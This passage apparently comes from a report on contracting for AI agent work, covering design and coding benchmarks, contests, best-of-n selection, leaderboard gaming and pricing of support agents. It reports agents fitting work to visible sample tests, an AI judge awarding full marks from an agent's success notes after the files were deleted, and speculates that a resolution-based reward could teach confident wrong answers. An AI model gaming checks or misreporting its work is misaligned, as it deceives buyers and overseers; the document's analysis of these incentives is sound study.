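Requirements for design work are harder to turn into tests. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 on briefs for packaging, advertising and similar work. A script played the client and gave feedback after each round. One check covered the form of the deliverables, such as whether the files existed and opened, and whether their number, size and format were correct. An AI judge then assessed whether the content met the brief.

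All scored work on the 32 main assignments passed the formal check in full, but that check is like a contract clause that counts deliverables without inspecting them. The judge flagged at least one broken requirement in 13 of Astra's 32 assignments and 5 of Claude's 28. Claude ran out of time on the other four.

These flags are much weaker evidence than the maintainers' reviews, because no designer confirmed them. In one assignment, the brief required six finished pictures once the client had chosen a direction. After the client chose one, Astra revised its earlier sketch, and the judge decided that the requirement didn't apply yet. Claude delivered six pictures but marked one as provisional, because it showed a hanging loop that wasn't in the client's picture of the product. The judge recorded this as a violation, so Claude got a worse mark than Astra despite delivering more.

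The systems also honestly explained some of the missing work. In one assignment, neither system produced the revision the client wanted, but both reported this and asked the client for a decision. In another, the client wanted to keep a version that neither system had made, so a human designer would also have had to ask.

Pan and Wang describe an earlier test of the judge that should worry anyone who lets suppliers report on their own work. They deleted the finished pictures from one assignment but left the agent's notes describing its success. The judge in use at the time gave full marks, while a replacement that looked only at the files gave zero.

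### Skipped, misread or too difficult

The failures in these studies are of three kinds, which call for different remedies:

| Kind of failure | Example for the import tool | What should fix it | Closest examples in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips work that the check doesn't cover | It knows duplicates occur but ignores them because no sample file has any | Stating the requirement and adding it to the check | Products fitted to two sample cases; Wang and Zhang's lowered standards |
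| The agent misreads the request | It takes "import customer records" to mean new customers only | Clarifying the request | Reinterpreted requirements; unclear design briefs |
| The job is beyond the agent's ability | It tries to merge duplicates and mixes up two customers | A stronger model, a smaller job or more attempts | Products that crash, or still have a fault that feedback had named |

No study measured how common each kind is, and the kinds overlap. An agent that can't merge duplicates reliably may decide that listing them is good enough, which looks like skipping but starts with lack of ability. METR's categories describe faults, not their causes, so a fix that fails to solve the problem could belong to any of the three kinds. The rejections for poor code quality are the best candidates for skipped work, but some of them probably happened because the agent didn't know the project's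 conventions.

The economic models of quality shading explain only the first kind, because they assume that the supplier understands the request and could do the work but gains by leaving some of it out. An AI agent gains this way only if training penalizes token use, its token limit is tight, or extra work makes it less likely to pass the check. The products fitted to sample cases match this account fairly well, because work on the hidden requirements would not have raised the score the agent could see. But an agent might also fit its product to the sample cases because it had no other way to raise that score.

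When an agent misreads a request, the theory of incomplete contracts explains why the request had gaps but not how the agent will fill them. One would expect a fixed-price supplier to choose the cheapest reading it could defend. Some reinterpretations look like this, and the agent in the cattrs example called its choice the "simplest implementation" when asked about it. But it was also trying to preserve error messages that its first plan would have lost, as a conscientious programmer might. Bajari and Tadelis advise making changes easy when plans have gaps, and an agent that stops to ask a question is following that advice.

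Payment terms cannot give a supplier an ability it lacks, and a stricter check only reveals the failure sooner. Economists treat ability as a problem of choosing suppliers, which buyers can do through bidding, menus of contracts or prizes. A buyer of AI work has the same options, and can also run several attempts and keep the best.

None of these studies tests the prediction that pass/fail training without a penalty for token use leaves the unchecked qualities of the work about the same. Testing it would require maintainers to review work by the same model before and after training on a narrow set of tests, with and without that penalty. The studies also gave the agents no reason to think that some qualities would go unchecked. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 gave more attention to what they believed their grader wanted, so an agent that expects a maintainer's review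 may write better code than one that expects only tests.

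## Evidence on contests and on choosing the best of several attempts

When an agent can do a job but often fails, the buyer can run it several times and keep the best result, much as a contest sponsor does. How well this works depends on whether extra entrants make everyone try less hard and whether the buyer can recognise the best entry. Programming contests provide good evidence on the first question, and online leaderboards provide good evidence on the second.

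### More rivals in programming contests

TopCoder, a company that produces software for clients by holding contests, also runs regular contests to rank its programmers. Entrants have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software runs each program through hundreds of tests, and a correct program earns more points the sooner its author submits it. TopCoder divides the entrants, usually several hundred, into "rooms" of at most 20 people, and each room has its own winner.

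Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared rooms that worked on the same problem between 2001 and 2007. They had 9,661 results, one for each problem in each room, covering 645 problems. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, and the exact number was largely a matter of chance, partly because some people signed up and didn't appear. After adjusting for the skill of the people in each room, they estimated the effect of each extra rival:

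| Change in points for each extra rival | All problems | Problems from one field | Problems that combine fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Five extra rivals lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by about 8 percent. The best score hardly changed overall, because a larger group is also more likely to include somebody with an excellent answer. Problems from a single field, such as geometry, usually have a standard solution, so extra entrants do little except discourage the others. For problems that combine fields, which have no standard solution, the greater chance of an excellent answer outweighed the lost effort. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear, but the gain of 2.2 points might not be.

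Nobody measured effort directly. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so lower scores probably reflect less concentration, though crowded rooms might also make people nervous. The drop was about the same in contests without cash prizes, so money was not the main reason.

Strong and weak programmers also react differently to competition. In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti analysed 14,042 results from 2,775 programmers in contests with cash prizes. Going from 17 to 19 people in a room made almost no difference to the weakest, who had little chance of winning. It lowered the scores of those in the middle, who usually gained another close rival. Only about the top 5 percent did better, probably because they expected to win and worked a little harder to stay ahead. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025), a study of 16,846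 programmers, found that meeting old rivals improved the scores of skilled programmers and harmed those of less skilled ones.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti also used a model fitted to their data to simulate larger rooms. Going from 14 people to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386. The rise in the top score looks too large, since it comes to about 35 points for each extra rival and the earlier study found almost no change in the best score. The earlier scores covered one problem and these cover three, but that explains only part of the difference. The simulation also goes well beyond the data, which came from rooms of 15 to 20 people.

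Copies of an AI model don't slacken as their number grows, so for them only the benefit of extra attempts matters. The TopCoder data give a very rough estimate of that benefit. Each extra rival lowered the 90th-percentile score by 9.4 points but the best score by only 0.9, which suggests that the extra attempt added about 8 points to the best score.

TopCoder's tests also identified the best entry fairly reliably, at least for correctness and speed. Nobody scored the programs for readability, so the contests provide no evidence on whether having more entrants affects aspects of quality that aren't checked.

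### Many submissions to one public score

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, lets entrants submit predictions many times for a set of test cases whose answers they are not given. It publishes each submission's score on one part of the set immediately. The score on the other part determines the winner and stays private until the contest ends. An entrant who keeps adjusting a program to raise the public score may fit it to the peculiarities of the publicly scored cases, which researchers call *overfitting*.

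*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, that drew nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led on the public score had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise that score, and it fell to eighth place on the private score.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found that overfitting was unusual. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points, and about equally often in either direction. Even among the top tenth of submissions to the four busiest contests, the gap was at most about one point. Five contests had larger gaps, but four of those had very little test data, and the fifth had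 not divided its test cases at random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), covering more recent contests, also finds that the two scores generally move together, with some large exceptions.

The size of the test set explains much of this. Suppose 100 entrants submit programs that each get 80 percent of cases right, with independent errors. The luckiest program would score about 81 percent on 10,000 test cases and about 90 percent on 90 cases. If a company tested 100 such import tools on twenty sample files, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one loaded all twenty, even though it would fail on a fifth of the files in real use. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

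Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores it publishes, according to Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). Roelofs and colleagues doubt that such limits help much and think differences between the test data and the real data are a bigger problem. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, still uses the private score because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

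The Kaggle results are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the prediction that suppliers deliver only what is checked. When the check is large and resembles the real job, the easiest way to score well is usually to do the job well. But the private score measures only predictions, so an entrant can win with a program that is slow or impossible to maintain.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

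Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers to their questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published the score of only the one they preferred. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

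The size of the advantage is disputed. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also says any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows.

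In a real test, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena rightly answers that this is ordinary statistical noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer with many versions can benefit from the noise. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

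Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is reasonable as long as the published score isn't inflated by luck. If a developer tested more than 10 versions, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

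Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes the effect of luck but not of voters' bias. If voters like long or flattering answers, a developer with 27 versions can pick the one they like most for those qualities, and new voters will still prefer it.

Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that the test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Still, one would expect this pattern when a developer trains a model for a particular check.

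### Best-of-n with an imperfect grader

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that choosing among too many attempts can make the result worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then had a smaller model choose the best of n answers and used the large model to score its choice. The language models were versions of GPT-3, which are now very old.

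They found that the true gain follows

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The constant α reflects how well the grader recognises quality at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that ability. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it also fit results for up to 60,000. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 for both graders, and gives the gain in standard deviations of true quality.

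| Attempts | Weaker grader (β = 0.25) | Better grader (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the weaker grader, choosing from 60,000 attempts gives a worse result than choosing from 10. The two graders give similar results when there are few attempts, so a buyer learns little from trying only a few about how many would be too many.

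Normally distributed errors would not cause such a decline, so some of the graders' errors were of another kind, probably high scores for unusual bad answers. Larger graders and graders with more training data did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall. Penalizing drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

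Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the useful amount of selection depends on the grader's training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller graders on up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

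√(the smaller of ln M and K)

This explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. For best-of-n, K grows with the logarithm of n, so the useful number of attempts rises roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, extra attempts can only exploit the grader's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the maximum gain by only about 35 percent.

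### Coding agents and pass/fail tests

Neither of these best-of-n studies involved coding agents, but the AgentSWE results show the promise and risk of repeated attempts at a programming job. A buyer who could recognise the best of GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at the tutoring program would gain 38 points over picking at random.

Buyers often can't tell which attempt is best. In the same study, the 11 newly built products that did best on the sample cases did slightly worse on the new cases than the average of all 50 attempts. The attempts covered different jobs, so this isn't strictly a test of choosing among several attempts at the same job, but choosing by the sample score would have been no better than choosing at random.

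Pass/fail tests limit the benefit of extra attempts because bad work can also pass. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Suppose 30 percent of an agent's attempts pass and are good, another 30 percent pass but are bad, and the rest fail. The buyer requests several independent attempts and accepts any one that passes. The last two columns add a reviewer who rejects nine out of ten bad versions and none of the good ones.

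| Attempts | Good result, tests only | Bad result, tests only | Good result, with reviewer | Bad result, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 47% | 47% | 64% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 89% | 9% |

If the buyer relies on tests alone, more attempts raise its chance of getting something, but half of what it accepts is bad however many it makes. After the first few attempts, improving the check helps much more than adding more attempts. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gains from extra attempts would be smaller than in the table.

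A buyer who runs attempts one after another and stops at the first version that passes the tests needs 1.7 attempts on average. Running ten at once costs about six times as much and gives the same mix of good and bad results, though it may be faster. The extra money makes sense only if the buyer can compare the versions that pass.

### A prize or a pile of drafts

Running several agents resembles a prize contest when different suppliers compete at their own expense and the buyer can judge the results well. For example, a company might invite three AI providers to build its import tool at their own expense, use each version for a month on real files, and pay for the best. If the providers used different models, their mistakes would be less alike. The TopCoder results suggest such a contest would help most with a problem that has no standard solution, such as matching records of the same customer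 when names and addresses differ between offices.

Effort could fall in such a contest, as it did at TopCoder, because a provider with a one-in-ten chance of being paid might use a cheaper model or allow it fewer tokens.

If the company instead runs ten copies of one model, pays for all of them and keeps the version that passes the most tests, the arrangement is less like a contest than like one supplier submitting ten drafts to the same inspector. Each extra draft is another chance for the tests to miss a fault. Meta's 27 versions on Chatbot Arena were closer to this than to a contest among 27 developers. The company should therefore hold back some tests and use them only on the winning draft. It should also record how many drafts it tried, since a perfect score from one draft in a hundred means much less than a perfect score from the only draft.

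If the same twenty files decide the winner, any flaw in that test affects the choice even among ten different models. TopCoder partly addresses this by letting entrants test each other's code. After the programming phase, they have 15 minutes to examine it and submit test cases to try to break it. They earn 50 points for a success and lose 25 for a failure, and TopCoder adds each successful case to the tests for everyone. A company could likewise have each agent write tests for the others' import tools. This would work best with different models, because a copy of the same model that swaps the day and month in 03/04 would probably write a test that expects the wrong date.

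## How AI agents are priced, and what the pricing rewards

If a company runs ten copies of an agent and keeps the best output, it pays for all ten under token billing. If the provider charges only for an accepted result, the provider pays for the nine discarded outputs and decides whether to produce them at all.

According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, the two main ways of charging for AI in 2026 are by the token and by subscription. Agents that do one narrow job, particularly answering customers' questions, are priced in more ways. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* lists three prices for Salesforce's Agentforce agents: $125 a month per employee for unmetered use, $2 per conversation, or $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. Since July 2026, Salesforce has also sold a support agent at $2 per resolved case. Fin, formerly called Intercom and now owned by Salesforce,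 charges $0.99 per resolved case.

Suppose a shop's customers start 1,000 support conversations in a month, the agent takes five actions in each, and 600 end in a resolution.

| Price | Monthly bill | Who pays for the 400 failures |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per action | $500 | The shop |
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | The shop |
| $2 per resolution | $1,200 | The seller |
| $0.99 per resolution | $594 | The seller |

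OpenAI has begun to offer similar terms. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could choose to pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a support request.

Larger jobs are harder to price this way. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies greatly and is hard to predict, and it predicts that usage billing will remain the most practical option until forecasts improve. A provider quoting for a single import tool can't average out that variation the way a seller of support agents can over thousands of short conversations.

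### What token billing rewards

Token billing resembles time-and-materials, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect it to encourage wordy answers. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could also overstate the number of tokens without changing the text. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much for the word.

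Competition can make this worse. A provider can advertise a price per token 20 percent below its rival's, report 25 percent more tokens, and earn as much per answer as the rival while attracting customers who compare price lists.

If providers had to publish the probability of each token, customers could challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally intractable in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Their simple method splits some tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. In tests on answers to 600 prompts, it raised the bill for a small Llama model by up to 11.2 percent when the model could choose from nearly its full range of likely words, but by only 0.28 percent when the range was narrower. The extra income exceeded the cost of the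 check.

These results came from settings that make a model's word choice unusually random. The study shows that token billing would reward the practice and that customers would struggle to detect it, but it doesn't show that any provider does this.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If each character has the same price, this is the only rule that adds up token prices without ever rewarding a provider for misreporting how it split the text into tokens. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could instead charge $2.50 per million characters and keep the same average margin. The word "Damascus" would then cost the same however the provider split it.

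But the margin on individual answers would vary. If a million tokens cost the provider $5 to generate, its margin would be 50 percent on text that averages four characters per token but 20 percent on text that averages 2.5, a ratio that might be common in some languages.

Charging by the character doesn't discourage padding, because the provider still earns more for a longer answer. It also does little to prevent overcharging for the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, if customers can't see that text and count it.

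### What flat and per-action prices reward

A subscription reverses the incentive, because the provider receives the same fee however much the customer uses. Each token it saves adds to its profit, so Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect it to settle for lower quality. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which some users found had become worse at complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said this was because the model now decided how long to think and its default effort had been set to a middle level.

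Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a way to raise profit. That explanation fits customers on a flat fee, but customers who pay by the token pay less when the model does less reasoning, so the same change could reduce the provider's income from them. The changes were also meant to make answers faster. The case is better evidence of how a provider can cut its costs than of its motive for doing so.

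Charging by the action resembles the unit prices in highway contracts. The seller bears the extra cost when an action runs long, but earns more if the agent takes six actions to do a job that needs three. In an example from Salesforce, a sales agent explains the difference between two products and books a meeting. This might take three to six actions and cost $0.30 to $0.60, so the buyer's bill can double depending on how the agent divides the work.

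### What counts as a resolution

Under a price per resolution, the seller's profit on an average conversation is

profit = p × price − c

where p is the share of conversations that count as resolved and c is the average cost of running one. On its own help site, Salesforce reports, Agentforce resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries. At $2 a resolution, a seller with that rate makes money as long as a conversation costs it less than $1.40. In Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*, the editor Peter Chittum makes the same point, that the price works only if computing costs are low and the success rate is high.

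The seller can raise p by solving more problems or by having more conversations count as solved, so the definition of a resolution is the most important term in the contract.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for buyers, Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Fin calls the second case an assumed resolution. The buyer therefore pays $0.99 when a customer gives up in frustration and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

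**Salesforce.** The launch announcement promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". The formal definition that Martin obtained from Prasad Raje, a senior vice president, has three parts:

- The customer and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
- The customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
- The conversation ends without a transfer to a person, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

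If the customer says nothing more, Salesforce counts the case as resolved after two hours in a messaging channel or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". The buyer therefore also pays when a dissatisfied customer leaves without complaining.

Zendesk, a support-software company, bills only for "verified" resolutions. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes these from "contained" resolutions, in which the agent handled a request and no person had to step in. A verified resolution also has "additional signals confirming the outcome was complete and satisfactory". A language model run by Zendesk reads the conversation and decides whether it qualifies, according to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Atlassian, another software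 company, also uses its own language model as the judge, according to *About customer service agent resolutions*.

Zendesk's test is stricter than counting a customer's silence as a resolution. It is also stricter than Zendesk's earlier rules, under which its AI only had to confirm that the answer was relevant. Buyers should check which figure they are looking at, because the resolution rate on Zendesk's dashboard has included contained cases since May 2026. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, this change raises the rate from 40 to 60 percent, while the agent's work and the bill stay the same.

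*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a Fin buyer's post on the vendor's forum, reviews 40 of the buyer's support tickets from four weeks. Fin had marked 16 as resolved, but the buyer judged that it had not solved nine of those. That leaves seven real successes, or 17.5 percent instead of 40. If Fin charged for all 16, each real success cost $2.26. The sample is tiny, the buyer was dissatisfied, and nobody else judged the tickets. In some of the disputed tickets, the buyer's own staff had replied after Fin. The vendor had told an audience that such a reply would cancel the charge, but then said on the forum that this was wrong.

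### Whether a resolution is a good outcome to pay for

The aircraft-engine, job-training and Work Programme contracts suggested three conditions for paying on outcomes. The support sellers meet them only in part.

| Condition | Fin | Salesforce | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller earns more only when the buyer gains | Partly met: silence counts as success | Partly met: silence counts as success | Closer: the case needs signs of a satisfactory outcome |
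| The seller can't influence the measurement | Partly met: the rule is fixed, but Fin's software detects frustration | Partly met: the rule is fixed, but Salesforce's agent conducts the conversation | Not met: Zendesk's own model decides |
| The seller can't profit from easy cases | Not met: one price for easy and hard questions | Not met: one price for easy and hard questions | Not met: one unit of billing for each case |

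Counting a customer's silence as a resolution weakens the seller's reason to improve its answers. Suppose a cheap model gives 100 customers a wrong answer, after which 60 ask for a person and 40 leave. At $0.99 per resolution, the seller still collects $39.60. A stronger model that helped all 100 would bring in $99, or about 59 cents more per customer. If that model costs 70 cents more per conversation, the seller will stay with the cheap one. If the seller were paid only for real solutions, the stronger model would bring in 99 cents more per customer, which would cover the extra cost.

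The rules also give sellers a reason to make their agents guess, though asking a clarifying question is often the better way to handle a vague request. If the customer never replies, the buyer pays $0.99 when Fin has guessed at an answer and nothing when it has asked a clarifying question. Fin and Salesforce also lose the charge when an unsatisfied customer reaches a person, which gives them a reason to make that harder. Fin's buyers can limit this by setting rules for when the agent must hand over to a person.

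For sales conversations, Fin charges $9.99 when it finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it finds that one doesn't. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them and earns about ten times as much for passing a borderline prospect as for rejecting one.

Favouring easy cases may do less harm here than in the Work Programme. When an agent quickly hands a difficult complaint to a person, the agent costs the buyer nothing, and the customer probably prefers the handover. The larger risk is that the buyer pays $2 for each question the customer could have answered from the shop's help page.

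TechRadar reports that Zendesk has promised to have a dedicated AI model independently verify every resolution. A second model may catch mistakes that the first one missed, but it still belongs to the company sending the bill. Salesforce offers transcripts to buyers who dispute a charge so that they can see whether it applied its rules correctly, which helps only if the rules are good. A buyer can do better by having its own staff read a random sample of billed conversations and counting how many of those customers call or write again within a week. Fin's refund covers only customers who return to the same conversation.

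Buyers and their customers can cheat too. Martin points out that somebody could keep an agent talking and then claim to be dissatisfied, so that the seller pays for the tokens and earns nothing.

### A contract that shares the value

Economists have also designed contracts for a problem that none of these prices solves directly: the buyer can't see which model did the work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson let the provider choose between a cheap model and a strong one and decide how many tokens to spend. The provider receives a share α of the value of the result and pays for its own tokens:

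provider's profit = α × q − c × x

Here x is the number of tokens, c the cost of each and q the accuracy, with each percentage point worth one unit of value. Accuracy rises with tokens but levels off:

q = M × (1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

M is the model's highest possible accuracy, k is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it produces anything useful. For each model, the provider keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

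x = b + (1/k) × ln(α × M × k / c)

It then compares the two profits. Sreenivas and Larson estimated M, k and b for small open models on competition mathematics. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, they found M = 50, k = 0.00529 and b = 134. For the 3-billion-parameter version, they found M = 82, k = 0.00473 and b = 177. They set the cost per token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger.

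| Provider's share | Model | Tokens | Accuracy | Provider's profit | Value left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 billion | 657 | 46.8% | 10.8 | 32.8 |
| 30% | 3 billion | 549 | 67.9% | 9.4 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 1 billion | 711 | 47.6% | 15.5 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 3 billion | 610 | 71.4% | 16.4 | 42.9 |

When the provider's share of the value is 30 percent, it uses the smaller model because that earns it more, though the buyer would much prefer the larger one. At 40 percent, the provider chooses the larger model, and the buyer ends up with 42.9 instead of 32.8 despite giving up more of the value. In theory, the provider switches at 36.7 percent. A simple learning program that started without the estimates of M, k and b switched at 40.9 percent, though Sreenivas and Larson had built its inputs from the theory's profit formula.

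The buyer does best by paying the lowest share that triggers the switch, which leaves it about 44.6. If the buyer settles for the smaller model, the best contract pays a share of about 14 percent and leaves the buyer 37.2. The buyer can therefore lose more by setting the share too low than by setting it too high.

A flat price per resolution works in much the same way. If a person would have cost the shop $5 to handle a case, $0.99 gives the seller about a fifth of the value, too little to trigger the switch in the Llama example. That example is weak evidence about real prices, because Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the token costs so that a switch would occur. They also assume that the buyer can measure accuracy perfectly and for free, so their model leaves out quality that goes unchecked.

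### A contract that inspects some of the work

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues drop the assumption that checking is free. In their model, the buyer first sees a rough signal that costs nothing, then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection. They calculated the best contract from benchmark data on answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection was a person's judgment of whether it beat a reference answer, and a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer.

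The best contract inspects only the short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for a long answer that nobody inspects. The provider's expected payment for using a given model is

0.47 × P(short) × P(wins, if short) + 0.03 × P(long)

In an invented example, a strong model writes short answers half the time and 60 percent of them win, while a cheap model writes them 30 percent of the time and 20 percent win. The strong model earns the provider 15.6 cents an answer and the cheap one 4.9 cents, so the provider will use the strong model as long as it costs no more than 10.7 cents extra per answer to run.

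With the real data, this contract led the provider to use GPT-4o and left the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without the second step. The figure depends on the assumed value of $2 and on models that are now old.

The contract calls for inspecting short answers partly because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer ones than the more expensive GPT-4o. It is designed for a provider whose only choice is which model to use. A real provider could tell the cheaper model to be brief, and length would then be a much weaker sign of which model had written the answer. Buyers who pay according to such a signal should expect it to become less reliable, as the job-training targets did.

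Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer gains from it. In one of the paper's examples, a strong model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the buyer has to spend 1 on an inspection to find out whether the provider used it, which leaves the buyer with nothing.

Random checks reduce the cost of inspection. A buyer who inspects one short answer in a hundred and pays $47 if it is good gives the provider the same average income as a buyer who inspects them all and pays $0.47 for each good one. In theory, the buyer could keep raising the payment and inspecting less often, but few providers would accept a one-in-a-million chance of $470,000. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection can still save money under the more realistic rule that an inspection may reduce the payment but never raise it.

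### How a price reaches the agent

All these contracts create incentives for the provider, which can respond the same day by sending requests to a different model, changing the instructions or lowering the token limit. A new price doesn't change the model itself until somebody retrains it.

Retraining takes longer and changes the agent more deeply. Fin's agent runs on Apex, a model the company owns and built for customer support, according to Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, reported in September that the purchase had closed. A seller that trains its own model and charges by the resolution could use the billing rule as the training reward. There is no evidence that Fin does this, but the appeal is obvious because billing already labels each conversation as resolved or not.

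A model trained that way would learn whatever makes customers stop writing. Often that is a correct answer, but it could also be a confident wrong one or a reply so long that the customer gives up. The behavior would persist even if the seller later changed its prices, and would also affect buyers who had never paid per resolution.
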